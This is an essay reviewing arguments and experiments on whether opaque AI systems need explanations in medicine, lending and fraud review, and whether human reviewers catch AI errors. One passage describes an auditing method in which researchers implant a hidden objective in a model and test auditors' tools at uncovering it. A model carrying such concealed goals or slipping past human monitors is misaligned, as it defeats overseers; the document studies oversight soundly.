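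### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems by comparing them to drugs that doctors used before anyone understood how they worked. Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although it is still uncertain why it works. London argues that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or wrong, so a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than a theory of why it should. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. He also argues that less accurate systems harm patients, by missing disease or by sending healthy people for unnecessary tests. He concludes that where causal knowledge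 is lacking, hospitals shouldn't give up accuracy to get a system they can explain.

A well-known example seems to count against London. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replied that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, but that it would be a mistake to use it for the different task of deciding who needs intensive care. He would allow a system only for the specific tasks on which it has been tested.

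That rule would prevent the mistake only if someone noticed that the two tasks were different. A test on past records would not reveal the problem, because the records don't show how the patients with asthma would have done without intensive care.

London's conclusion also matters only when accuracy and explainability conflict. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between them, and Grote and Buchholz observe that many supposed trade-offs are false on closer examination. If a hospital can get a readable model as accurate as the network, the argument from aspirin gives it no reason to choose the network.

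### Believing a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what could justify a physician in believing an opaque system. They imagine "dose-AI", which calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, and that people can establish that dose-AI is such a process without following its computation. On this view, which they call computational reliabilism, physicians are therefore justified in believing that its doses are right.

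Reliability requires more than a high test score. Developers should compare the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results don't depend on incidental choices in how they built the model. The system's history of successes and failures also counts, as does expert judgement. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

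Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations could justify the physician's belief. If a second program produces a heatmap of the network, she needs a reason to think the heatmap shows what the network did, and the second program may be just as opaque. But researchers can test a heatmap without knowing how the second program works, for example by deletion, which gives the same kind of evidence that reliabilists accept for the network itself. Durán and Jongsma eventually include transparency among the signs of reliability. At one point they call it necessary, though not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it.

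Durán and Jongsma conclude that a physician can be justified in trusting a system's result without being justified in acting on it, and that she must still weigh the options with the patient or family. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One physician gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction, so its reliability can't settle which of them is right. In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) take up this gap between trusting a result and acting on it. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

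### Reaching the same ends by other means

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that they can often achieve these ends in other ways. She concludes that people can use an algorithm responsibly without interpreting it, and that insisting on interpretation makes them overlook other solutions.

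Buijsman reviews the substitutes Krishnan offers for explanations. For justification, she appeals to reliability, much as Durán and Jongsma do. To find discrimination, an auditor can compare a lender's decisions across groups of applicants, and developers can correct many biases without knowing how the model works inside. She thinks people can combine their judgement with the model's if they know only which features it considered.

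She also thinks a causal account of a network may be the wrong kind of answer. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of her paper, it would be like asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired. The physician wants to know what supports the diagnosis, and she may not learn that from a true description of the network's activity.

The argument depends on whether the substitutes work. Buijsman thinks the third is unlikely to, because feature attributions have rarely improved people's decisions in experiments. But those experiments tested scores for how much each feature mattered, and Krishnan needs only a list of what the model used. If the physician knows from such a list that the network's only input was the X-ray, she knows that its score doesn't reflect the patient's fever, and she can give the fever its due weight. But she can't tell from the list whether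 this particular score was based on the lung or on the text marker.

### The person between the model and the result

Buijsman interprets all these defences as appeals to outcomes. They resemble what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, in which a procedure such as a criminal trial is just if it leads to the right result often enough. In the main reply, Buijsman accepts this standard but notes that in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision. That person may ignore the model when it is right or follow it when it is wrong, so an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it hinders good joint decisions by clinicians and machines or keeps a model from working on new kinds of cases.

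London could accept much of this. He asked for trials that compare a system with standard care and measure patient outcomes, and those outcomes would reflect any mistakes physicians made in using the system. The reply is a stronger objection to a hospital that installs the network because it was 90 per cent accurate on a test set.

Buijsman first describes an experiment from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the output of a system that was 86 per cent accurate, and could then change their answers. In Buijsman's account, the control group was right 55.5 per cent of the time without the system's help and 53.9 per cent with it. He attributes this to people keeping their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements with the system.

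These numbers don't fit together if they all describe the same reviews. When a question has two possible answers and the person and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. If people switch to the system's answer in a share *k* of disagreements, regardless of who is right, their accuracy becomes

new accuracy = old accuracy + *k* × (model accuracy − old accuracy)

With *k* = 0.28 and a model accuracy of 86 per cent, participants' accuracy should have risen from 55.5 to 64.0 per cent. It could have fallen only if they had accepted nearly all of the system's wrong answers and rejected most of its right ones. But if the system was right about only half of the reviews that participants saw, the formula gives 54.0 per cent, almost exactly the reported figure. Researchers often include extra system errors to measure over-reliance, as Sümer and colleagues did with the geneticists, so the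 86 per cent may describe the system's performance on a larger set of reviews.

If so, the experiment doesn't show that an accurate system failed to help. Lai and Tan's participants judged similar reviews and became more accurate when they saw the label of a similarly accurate model. Still, a group that rises to only 64 per cent with help from a system that is 86 per cent accurate is missing most of the benefit the system could give, which is enough to support Buijsman's general point.

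Telling people how accurate a system is may have little effect on how often they agree with it. Buijsman cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when they believed it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent when they believed it was 60 per cent accurate.

### Recruiters with a better assistant

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, studied the opposite problem, in which people rely too much on a good system. He argues that a better system gives people less reason to make an effort, and he uses a simple model to show how this can lower the accuracy of the final decision.

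Suppose that a recruiter values a correct decision at 1 and a wrong one at 0. She can evaluate a candidate carefully, which always gives the right answer but costs her 0.2 in effort, for a total of 0.8. Or she can simply follow the system. If it is right 75 per cent of the time, following it is worth 0.75, so she does the work herself and is always right. If it is right 85 per cent of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she follows it and her accuracy falls from 100 to 85 per cent. (Careful work doesn't guarantee a right answer in real life, as Dell’Acqua acknowledges, but the same tension would remain.)

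To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 applications for a job that required mathematical skill. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' numeracy, so he knew which candidates were above the threshold. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no assistant or one that was right 100 per cent, about 85 per cent or about 75 per cent of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their assistant was, practised with feedback, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

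Buijsman correctly reports that recruiters with the 85 per cent assistant did worse than those with the 75 per cent one, but this result depends on how Dell'Acqua measured performance. The difference in how often their decisions were right was not statistically significant. The difference was significant on a ten-point scale that also rewarded recruiters for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. The evidence that the better assistant led to more wrong decisions is therefore weak. The evidence that recruiters with the better assistant made less effort is firmer, since they spent significantly less time on each application.

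Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a stronger version of the story from a book by Ethan Mollick, in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all." The comparison with no AI is wrong. On average, both imperfect assistants improved performance over having no assistant, and recruiters with the perfect assistant did best, although they sometimes overruled it. The experiment does support the claim that ten extra points of model accuracy can fail to improve people's decisions.

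Buijsman cites a 2023 study of 758 management consultants as a case in which people did worse with AI than they would have alone. On a business problem for which the language model GPT-4 lacked some of the context, consultants who used it gave answers 23 per cent worse than those of consultants who didn't. Those who had been briefly trained to use it did worst. But GPT-4 was bad at this task, so the result shows the danger of relying on an inaccurate system. Advocates of reliability would not have approved it for that task.

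### Would explanations fix the problem?

Even if people use opaque systems badly, explanations may not help them use the systems well. Buijsman admits that in most experiments feature attributions and counterfactuals produced little or no improvement. But he argues that the explanations didn't make the systems less opaque, because participants usually couldn't predict the system's outputs any better after seeing them. In his view, the experiments therefore didn't test what happens when people understand a system.

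That is a reasonable interpretation of the null results, but it makes his claim hard to test. If an explanation counts as real only when it produces understanding, every failure can be attributed to a bad explanation. This interpretation also doesn't help a hospital choose among existing tools. A better test would first find explanations that improve people's predictions of a system and then measure whether the same people make more accurate decisions. It might start with the language models that Mayne and colleagues tested, although the observers who predicted those models' answers were also language models.

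Buijsman also cites some positive evidence from the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues and the work on partial explanations by de Jong and colleagues, where explanations designed for the task reduced over-reliance. In a third study, by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and they relied on it just as much after its answers became less accurate. The more they had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did afterwards. Explanations seem to have kept people more alert, which would be useful even if they brought no gain while the chatbot was accurate.

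He also argues more generally that people make the effort to explain important decisions to one another, and that they probably wouldn't if it didn't improve the decisions. This may be true of the reasons people give, but it is weak evidence about machines because, as Jin and colleagues argued, a machine can give a sensible explanation for a bad decision.

Dell'Acqua's model suggests that an explanation would help if it made careful evaluation easier. If it reduced the effort from 0.2 to 0.1, the recruiter's payoff would be 0.9 for checking and 0.85 for following the assistant that is right 85 per cent of the time, so she would start checking again. An explanation that only made her trust the assistant more would make her less likely to check. None of his recruiters received explanations, and the remedies he suggests are stronger incentives and more engaging tasks. The argument from outcomes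 therefore supports anything that makes checking easy or worthwhile, and many explanations do neither.

Buijsman's second argument from outcomes is that reasons help people find and correct mistakes after a decision. This argument doesn't depend on how well anyone used the system at the time.

### Reasons that don't depend on outcomes

If two courts convicted exactly the same people but only one heard the defendants, many people would say the other court wronged its defendants, including the guilty ones. Buijsman draws on work by Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that procedural justice requires giving defendants a chance to be heard even when this isn't needed to reach the right result. He presents four arguments for explainability that have a similar basis.

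Vredenburgh argues from a right to informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent one's interests to decision-makers. A loan applicant needs to know the rules in advance so that she can plan, and the reasons for a refusal so that she can object to a mistake or unfair treatment. Vaassen argues from personal autonomy. People lose some of their ability to direct their lives by their own goals if the decisions that shape their lives follow no pattern they can understand, even if the decisions are good.

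Lazar argues on political grounds that institutions using AI systems gain power over people, and that in a democracy this power needs a legitimate basis as well as good effects. He thinks explanations help people keep that power in check, and that an institution using an opaque system entirely for the common good would still lack a fully legitimate basis for its power. Chan applies the idea of respect to medicine. He thinks a physician who treats patients as people with dignity and autonomy must be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation to them.

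Some of these arguments require explanations to be faithful. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her income, when the model's decision actually depended on how often she had moved house. She could spend a year increasing her income and get the same refusal. As a basis for self-advocacy, this explanation would be worse than no explanation. It would still mislead her even if it were plausible or made the bank's staff more accurate.

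Durán and Jongsma dispute the argument that patients' autonomy requires explainable algorithms. They accept that a system that ranked treatments by how long patients live could override the wishes of a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. But they argue that the problem would be giving her only one option, which explaining the algorithm would not correct. If the system lists several suitable treatments and the physician explains their risks and benefits, the patient can choose by her own values without knowing how the system produced the list.

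This works well for choosing among treatments, but less well for diagnosis. The physicians in London's examples could not explain how aspirin worked, and were not disrespecting their patients, but they could still say why they were recommending it to a particular patient: he had a headache, and aspirin relieves headaches. The patient could reply that he had no headache. If a physician can say only that the network gave his X-ray a score of 0.7 and that such scores are usually right, the patient learns how likely the disease is but nothing about himself that he could confirm or deny.

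How much this should count against accuracy depends on one's values, and people who care only about results will not be persuaded. They could also point out that few patients would choose a worse diagnosis to get a better explanation of it. The four arguments are strongest where an institution has great power over someone who can't go elsewhere, as a court or a welfare office does.

### Telling people about the whole system

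A lender might try to satisfy these demands without explaining individual decisions. Buijsman describes proposals, one by Loi and colleagues and one of his own from 2024, under which an institution would publish its system's purpose, how the developers turned that purpose into something a model can optimise, and the model's accuracy and biases. It would also report how well human oversight works and how people can challenge decisions. None of this requires knowing how the model computes its outputs.

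Such disclosure would give people power over the system as a whole. If the public assumed that a lender's model predicted who would repay, but it actually predicts which customers will be profitable, people could object to that goal. They could also object if the model wrongly refuses women more often than men. Knowing roughly what information the lender uses would help them plan. This may be most of what citizens need to address Lazar's concern with legitimacy, since they usually argue about whether an institution should use a system at all.

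But, as Buijsman says, a system can be acceptable overall and still make mistakes about individuals. Suppose a lender decides 10,000 applications a year and gets 5 per cent wrong. The published figures could be excellent, but 500 people would still have received the wrong decision. One of them may have taken two years off to care for a parent, which the model treated like two years of failing to find work. Her data are correct and the system's goals are reasonable, so she needs to dispute the model's inference from the gap in her employment to a risk of default. She can't learn from statistics about 10,000 applicants that the model made that inference.

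### Explaining the decision but not the model

Buijsman argues that the final decision must be explainable but the model need not be, provided that people can give the reasons for the decision without referring to the model. On this view, people need not stop using deep learning systems where the stakes are high, even if explanations are necessary and nobody can yet provide good ones for these systems. The same condition leads him to advise against systems whose output has nearly the same content as the decision, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan that an employee merely approves. An opaque system may still contribute in other ways, and he gives three examples.

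The first, from Zhang and colleagues, is a system for suspected sepsis. It suggests hypotheses and the tests that would most reduce uncertainty about them, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The physician orders the tests and makes the diagnosis from the results, which she knows how to interpret and explain.

A physician's explanation of her diagnosis can be true and still leave out the system's influence, because the system helped determine which evidence she had. If it never proposed the test that would have revealed another disease, her reasons would not show the omission. Buijsman partly recognises this, since he assumes that physicians will remain skilled at deciding which tests a patient needs. They may lose that skill if a system proposes the tests every day.

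His second example is a Swedish study of breast cancer screening by Dembrower and colleagues. Normally two radiologists read each image. In the new arrangement, one radiologist and an AI system read it independently, and a flag from either could lead to further examination. Buijsman reports that this saved a lot of work and found more of the cancers. Because the radiologist doesn't see the system's output before judging the image, she can't over-rely on it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports higher accuracy from combining independent human and AI judgements than from giving people AI advice.

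Two independent readers together miss fewer cancers when they miss different ones. If each misses 20 per cent and their errors are unrelated, both miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But their false alarms also add up. If each wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy women, at least one of them flags nearly 10 per cent.

When only the AI system flags a woman's image, she may want to know why she needs further examination, but the radiologist who read the image saw nothing suspicious. Buijsman replies that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the system, because a physician makes it after the follow-up tests. That is true, but he also calls the screening decision high-stakes because false positives can have very serious consequences. If the screening decision needs its own explanation, this arrangement doesn't always provide one.

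The insurance example, from Zerilli and colleagues, fits his proposal best. An AI system scores each claim, and the company automatically pays those with high scores. An employee examines the rest without seeing the AI's assessment, knowing only that the claims are complicated and need human attention. The company pays many of these too, but a person makes every rejection and can explain it. Nobody needs an explanation for a payment they wanted, and regular checks on the automatic payments keep the system accurate.

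Even here the model affects how the company treats people. Suppose the system automatically pays 700 claims out of 1,000, including 20 that an employee would have rejected. An employee may then reject a customer's claim for the same weakness that one of those 20 had. She can get a good explanation of why her claim failed, but not of why it went to an employee when the other claim did not. This seems a much smaller injustice than a rejection without reasons, and the company could reduce it by raising the score required for automatic payment.

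The same design could work for loans, with the model approving applications automatically and only employees refusing them. It would be harder to apply to the biopsy, where neither answer is safe to automate because both ordering and forgoing one can harm the patient. The design also gives up the model's help on difficult cases. If the model is better than employees at those cases, withholding its output will lead to more mistakes.

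Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results, even though it is hard to use well, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. He doubts that this will happen easily where people have to either follow an output or actively disagree with it. Yet people with AI support do better on average than people without it, though often worse than the AI alone, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters gained from both imperfect assistants. Buijsman's concession may therefore apply to many systems already in use where the alternative is an unaided person. Only the procedural arguments would then count against those systems, and he doesn't say how many missed diagnoses he would accept for the sake of explainable decisions. He regards the lack of an explanation as a strong reason to look for a different role for the system, but not as grounds for a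 ban.

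## Do explanations make decisions easier to review and correct?

Most experiments on explanations score a decision when someone makes it. In a hospital or a bank, people often revisit the decision later. A colleague may check it, the person affected may appeal, and the organisation may change its practice after a mistake. An explanation that did not improve the original decision could still help at these later stages, and this is arguably its main value.

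The argument is that a reviewer needs to know the reasons for a decision unless she is going to make the whole decision again. If she knows the reasons, she can find the one that was wrong and tell others how to avoid the same mistake. The benefit is therefore that people find errors and avoid repeating them, and an experiment that ends after one session doesn't measure either.

Suppose physicians are right about 80 of 100 patients whether or not they see explanations, so the accuracy gain is zero. A reviewer then corrects 4 of the 20 errors without explanations, or 8 with them. If she changes no correct decisions, accuracy after review is 84 per cent without explanations and 88 per cent with them. If several of the errors had the same cause and the hospital removes it, later patients benefit too.

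Even the sources that come closest do not claim that review is the *main* value of explanations. Buijsman argues that reasons help people contest decisions and fix systems, but treats this as one of several grounds for wanting them. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, a proposal rather than an experiment, states that clear explanations enable secondary review and help detect hidden errors. It recommends keeping the model's version and rationale in the patient's record.

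Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, give the fullest account of review but are less enthusiastic about explanations. They draw on administrative law, in which courts review officials' decisions. They propose dividing the whole process of automated decision-making into technical and organisational parts, starting before anyone builds the system, and working out what each part should record. They think explanations of the model often give a regulator too little information, because much of what matters happens outside the model. For example, an explanation of one X-ray score wouldn't show that the hospital had bought a network tested only on adults and was using it on children.

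### Reviewing one biopsy decision

In the X-ray case, suppose that the network gave a score of 0.7 with the rationale "an irregular mass in the upper right lung, suspicious for malignancy", and the physician ordered a biopsy. A second physician reviews the order before the procedure. She first breaks the rationale into separate claims, including the unstated claim that the mass was the reason for the score. Then she checks each one:

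| Stated or implied reason | How she checks it | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| The upper right lung contains a mass | Looks at the film | Confirmed |
| The mass has an irregular border | Enlarges the film | Doubtful |
| The mass suggests cancer in this patient | Reads the history and earlier films | A film from four years ago shows the same mass at the same size |
| The mass raised the network's score | Covers the mass and runs the network again | The score falls only from 0.70 to 0.67 |

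A mass that hasn't grown in four years is unlikely to be cancer, so she has good reason to cancel the biopsy. If the earlier film were too blurred to compare, she would refer the case to a senior radiologist instead. She also records her disagreement with the first physician about the border, so that a later reader can see it as well as the outcome. She reports the last finding to the network's developers, because something other than the mass seems to have produced most of the score.

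With only a heatmap, she would have had to come up with the second and third claims herself before she could check them. Jin and colleagues criticized heatmaps for this reason.

A reviewer also needs to know what counts as an error. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two grounds for overturning a decision. One is that the decision was wrong about the facts, as when a university punishes a student for cheating and she did not cheat. The other is that the decision didn't follow from the evidence, as when a lender gives a high risk rating to someone whose record warrants a low one. A decision can be wrong about the facts and still follow from the evidence, as when a physician diagnoses cancer on strong evidence but the biopsy finds none. A reviewer who checks reasons should uphold that diagnosis, but a study that scored reviewers by the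 biopsy result would count this as a failure to catch an error.

Some systems produce explanations that suit this kind of checking. Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, built one that derives clinical explanations step by step from stored medical knowledge. They also published a table of 12,117 failed checks, listing the record, disease and feature involved in each. An explanation can be easy to follow and still start from a false premise, and they say that their evaluation establishes only that people can audit the structure of the explanations. They say that separate tests are needed to determine whether the explanations are clinically correct or useful.

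### How to tell whether review works

A test of the argument would give some reviewers the decisions and the records, give others the same material with explanations, and compare how many errors each group caught. But the share of errors caught can rise simply because reviewers become more suspicious. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
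| Wrong decisions flagged | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 90 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Errors left if reviewers reverse everything they flag | 150 | 220 |

Reviewers with explanations catch 50% more errors than reviewers without them, but raise twice as many false alarms. If the hospital reversed every flagged decision, it would end up with more than the 100 errors it started with, whether or not the reviewers had explanations. It would therefore have to examine the flagged cases again, and the time this takes is one drawback of the explanations.

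Agreement between reviewers is another possible measure, since good reasons should lead two competent people to the same verdict, but reviewers also differ for reasons unrelated to explanations. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports a study of people who check the matches that facial-recognition systems propose. People varied widely in their ability to tell faces apart, and the systems agreed most with those who were best at it. Parker's *Humans Monitoring AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which education experts reviewed identical recommended grades. Being told that an AI had produced the grades changed how the experts intervened. Agreement doesn't prove quality either, because two reviewers who believe the same convincing but false rationale will agree.

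The number of successful appeals is similarly ambiguous. It could rise because people have better grounds for appeal or because the system is making more mistakes, so a hospital or lender would also need to know the error rate. The most direct measure of learning is how often the same kind of error recurs after someone has found it, which none of the experiments below measured.

### Finding faults in a model

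Developers and auditors review models as well as decisions. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether heatmaps help people review models. They gave 43 people with some machine learning experience two tasks involving networks that detect trains and buses in photographs.

In the first task, people judged which of two networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. The researchers had trained one properly and the other on mislabelled data, so it had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks instead. In the second task, people predicted whether blurring a large part of an image would change a network's output. The participants first studied 32 examples for each task.

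Besides heatmaps from GradCAM and SmoothGrad, the researchers drew "oracle" heatmaps by simple rules that hinted at the right answers. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' oracle heatmaps always gave the answer away, provided that people worked out the rule. The table shows the accuracy of people who saw heatmaps both while studying the examples and while answering:

| Heatmap | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blurring |
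|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| GradCAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Oracle | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps only while studying the examples chose the better network 80 per cent of the time, but even that 12-point advantage was not significant. With only about six people in each group and margins of error of around 10 points either way, the experiment is weak evidence that heatmaps don't help. The oracle result is more informative, because people who were effectively shown the answer still got a quarter of the first task wrong and interpreted the highlights in widely varying ways.

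Im and colleagues also asked people to describe the networks, which is closer to writing an audit report. They conclude that explanations helped with this, but the results were mixed. In the first task, 41.7 per cent of people with oracle heatmaps mentioned that one network mistook other vehicles for trains or buses, compared with 16.7 per cent of people with no heatmap and 12.5 per cent of those with real heatmaps. In the second, the main pattern was that blurring never turned a "no train or bus" output into a positive one. Without heatmaps, 83.3 per cent of people mentioned this, but only 12.5 per cent of those with real heatmaps did. Some of them focused instead on theories about the angle of the vehicle or streaks of similar colour.

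Audits of language models have a slightly better record. In the test by Guo and colleagues, descriptions of a model's internal activity raised an auditor's accuracy by up to 0.04 at recognising a model trained on toxic comments, but the auditor was itself a language model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a more general version of this method, the auditing game. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, then measure how much better an auditor uncovers it with a given tool than without. They therefore know what the fault is and have a clear baseline. The paper warns that results can depend heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour, and that tools that work on implanted behaviours may fail on those that arise naturally.

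Explanations have also reportedly exposed real faults. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, several audits across multiple hospitals used SHAP to reveal biases related to sex and vital signs in algorithms for sepsis triage. The paper suggests storing such attributions in audit logs, so that a hospital's quality team can trace an unusual decision to its root cause. We would expect such benefits if explanations make decisions easier to review. But an auditor might have found the sex bias without any explanation, by comparing error rates for men and women, and an attribution doesn't necessarily identify the root cause of a decision.

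### Fraud analysts who can escalate

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing structured review with professionals. The study involved three fraud analysts who review card payments for a large online merchant. A model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approves most payments with scores below 500 and rejects those above 617, and the analysts review the uncertain cases in between. They can approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, not a deep network.

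The researchers measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the merchant, because approving a fraud and blocking an honest customer are not equally expensive. They used 500 payments for each kind of support:

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Accuracy | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 2.2% |
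| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding an explanation slowed them down without improving their decisions, and real explanations did no better than ones that listed random features or irrelevant details such as the last digits of an internet address. With LIME, the analysts said they were sure of 36 per cent of their decisions, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone, but they didn't escalate significantly fewer cases.

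An earlier study with the same analysts had attributed an increase in accuracy to explanations. In that study, half of the payments were fraudulent and the analysts couldn't escalate. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate for these cases, 15 per cent, and found no such benefit.

With only three analysts, the researchers couldn't assign different people to different conditions. Everyone saw payment details first, then scores, then explanations, with the random and irrelevant ones last, so practice may have affected the comparisons. The experiment also didn't test whether explanations made the senior analyst's decisions more accurate or faster, although reasons might matter most to her. Instead, the researchers assumed that she would always decide correctly and added ten minutes for each escalation. The results are therefore evidence against explanations helping the first reviewer,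 but provide little evidence about whether they help the senior analyst.

### Highlighting the evidence instead of the model

A related project suggests that people reviewing a model's decisions may benefit more from help with the evidence than from an explanation of the model. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a stand-in for the way conference organisers match papers to reviewers. They asked 271 people to decide which of three news articles a short summary described. A language model gave each article a similarity score. On the hard questions, all three articles covered much the same subject, and the article with the highest score was the correct answer only a third of the time.

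With the scores alone, people answered 46.6 per cent of the hard questions correctly. When SHAP highlighted the words that had raised or lowered each score, they got 35.2 per cent right. A third display did not show the model's reasons, but highlighted the sentences in each article that were most similar to each sentence of the summary, in a matching colour. People with the better version of this display were right 58.6 per cent of the time, and took about 33 seconds per question instead of 42. Most people in every group thought their highlights had helped.

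The successful display resembled the reviewer's approach to the biopsy. It presented the claims one at a time and directed people to the passage that would confirm or refute each. SHAP sometimes failed to highlight the one detail that distinguished the right article, because that detail had little effect on the score. Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on both this project and the fraud study, conclude in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) that researchers should design support for particular tasks instead of relying on general-purpose explanations. If they are right, the benefit of structured review comes partly from the structure itself, and a hospital could get much of the benefit without knowing how its network works.

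### Do explanations keep people alert?

Reviewers need to notice when a system gets worse after people have learned to trust it. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) provides the main evidence that explanations help. As Buijsman describes the study, people who had received only answers from a chatbot kept relying on it after it became less accurate. In a later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola writes that their earlier reliance made it harder for them to detect even obvious errors.

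The experiment compared giving people instructions, answers, or both, so the explanations Buijsman refers to were instructions for solving a puzzle. Such instructions let someone check the answer, but they needn't describe how the chatbot reached it. The result supports giving people a way to check answers, as Fok and Weld recommend, but has little bearing on faithful accounts of a model.

Other studies suggest that explanations can make decisions harder to review and correct. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 people solved traffic-route problems with a system that either gave reasons for its recommendations or didn't. The reasons led to more complacent behaviour. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), on the site SmarterArticles, describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch in which people recovered from 16.2 per cent of a language model's errors when it gave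 a fluent explanation and 37.5 per cent when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In a revised analysis, the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so they may be due to chance.

Comments generated by a second system can also weaken a review. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. They caught 36.7 per cent of the errors by themselves and 20.6 per cent with an AI assistant. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because the assistant helped them when the original answer was right. A hospital that employed reviewers to catch errors but measured only their overall accuracy would have missed this decline.

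Trained professionals may not notice when an AI gets worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90 per cent to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 per cent. Only 12.5 per cent volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly. Requiring some physicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the final stage they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

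The decline was much more abrupt than most real declines, and many of the physicians were still in training. The study didn't test explanations, but it is a reason to have someone other than the user review decisions. A reviewer with a log of several hundred cases can look for a pattern that a physician seeing one patient at a time might miss.

### Reviewing reasons that aren't the real ones

If the stated reasons didn't produce the decision, checking them won't show a reviewer why it was made. Babic and Cohen (2023) make this a central objection to explanations that a second program constructs after the fact, which they call "insincere-by-design." In a talk at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Babic gave the example of a judge who denies a prisoner parole and a court clerk who says it was because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. Even in a structured review, a reviewer could confirm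 that the shirt was orange and learn nothing about why the judge denied parole.

According to a review of their article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, people who compare the explanations they were given may find that these imply different decision rules, and may lose trust in the whole system. The review adds that nobody can judge whether a system's rules are acceptable from explanations that don't reliably reflect them.

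One reply is that a reviewer can often correct a decision without knowing what caused it. In the biopsy example, the four-year-old film was a good reason to cancel the procedure, whatever had caused the network's score. The first three of the four checks concerned the patient, and the last concerned the network. An unfaithful rationale could still be useful if it led the reviewer to the earlier film.

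But this reply applies to only some errors. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of her neighbourhood, and the explanation given is that she has been in her job for only five months. If that is true and a lender could reasonably refuse her for it, the reviewer will uphold the refusal and never learn about the neighbourhood. Preventing repeated errors also depends on faithfulness. If the rationales for 20 needless biopsies all include irregular masses, the developers may retrain the network on thousands of extra images of masses, but the needless biopsies will continue if the real cause was the text marker.

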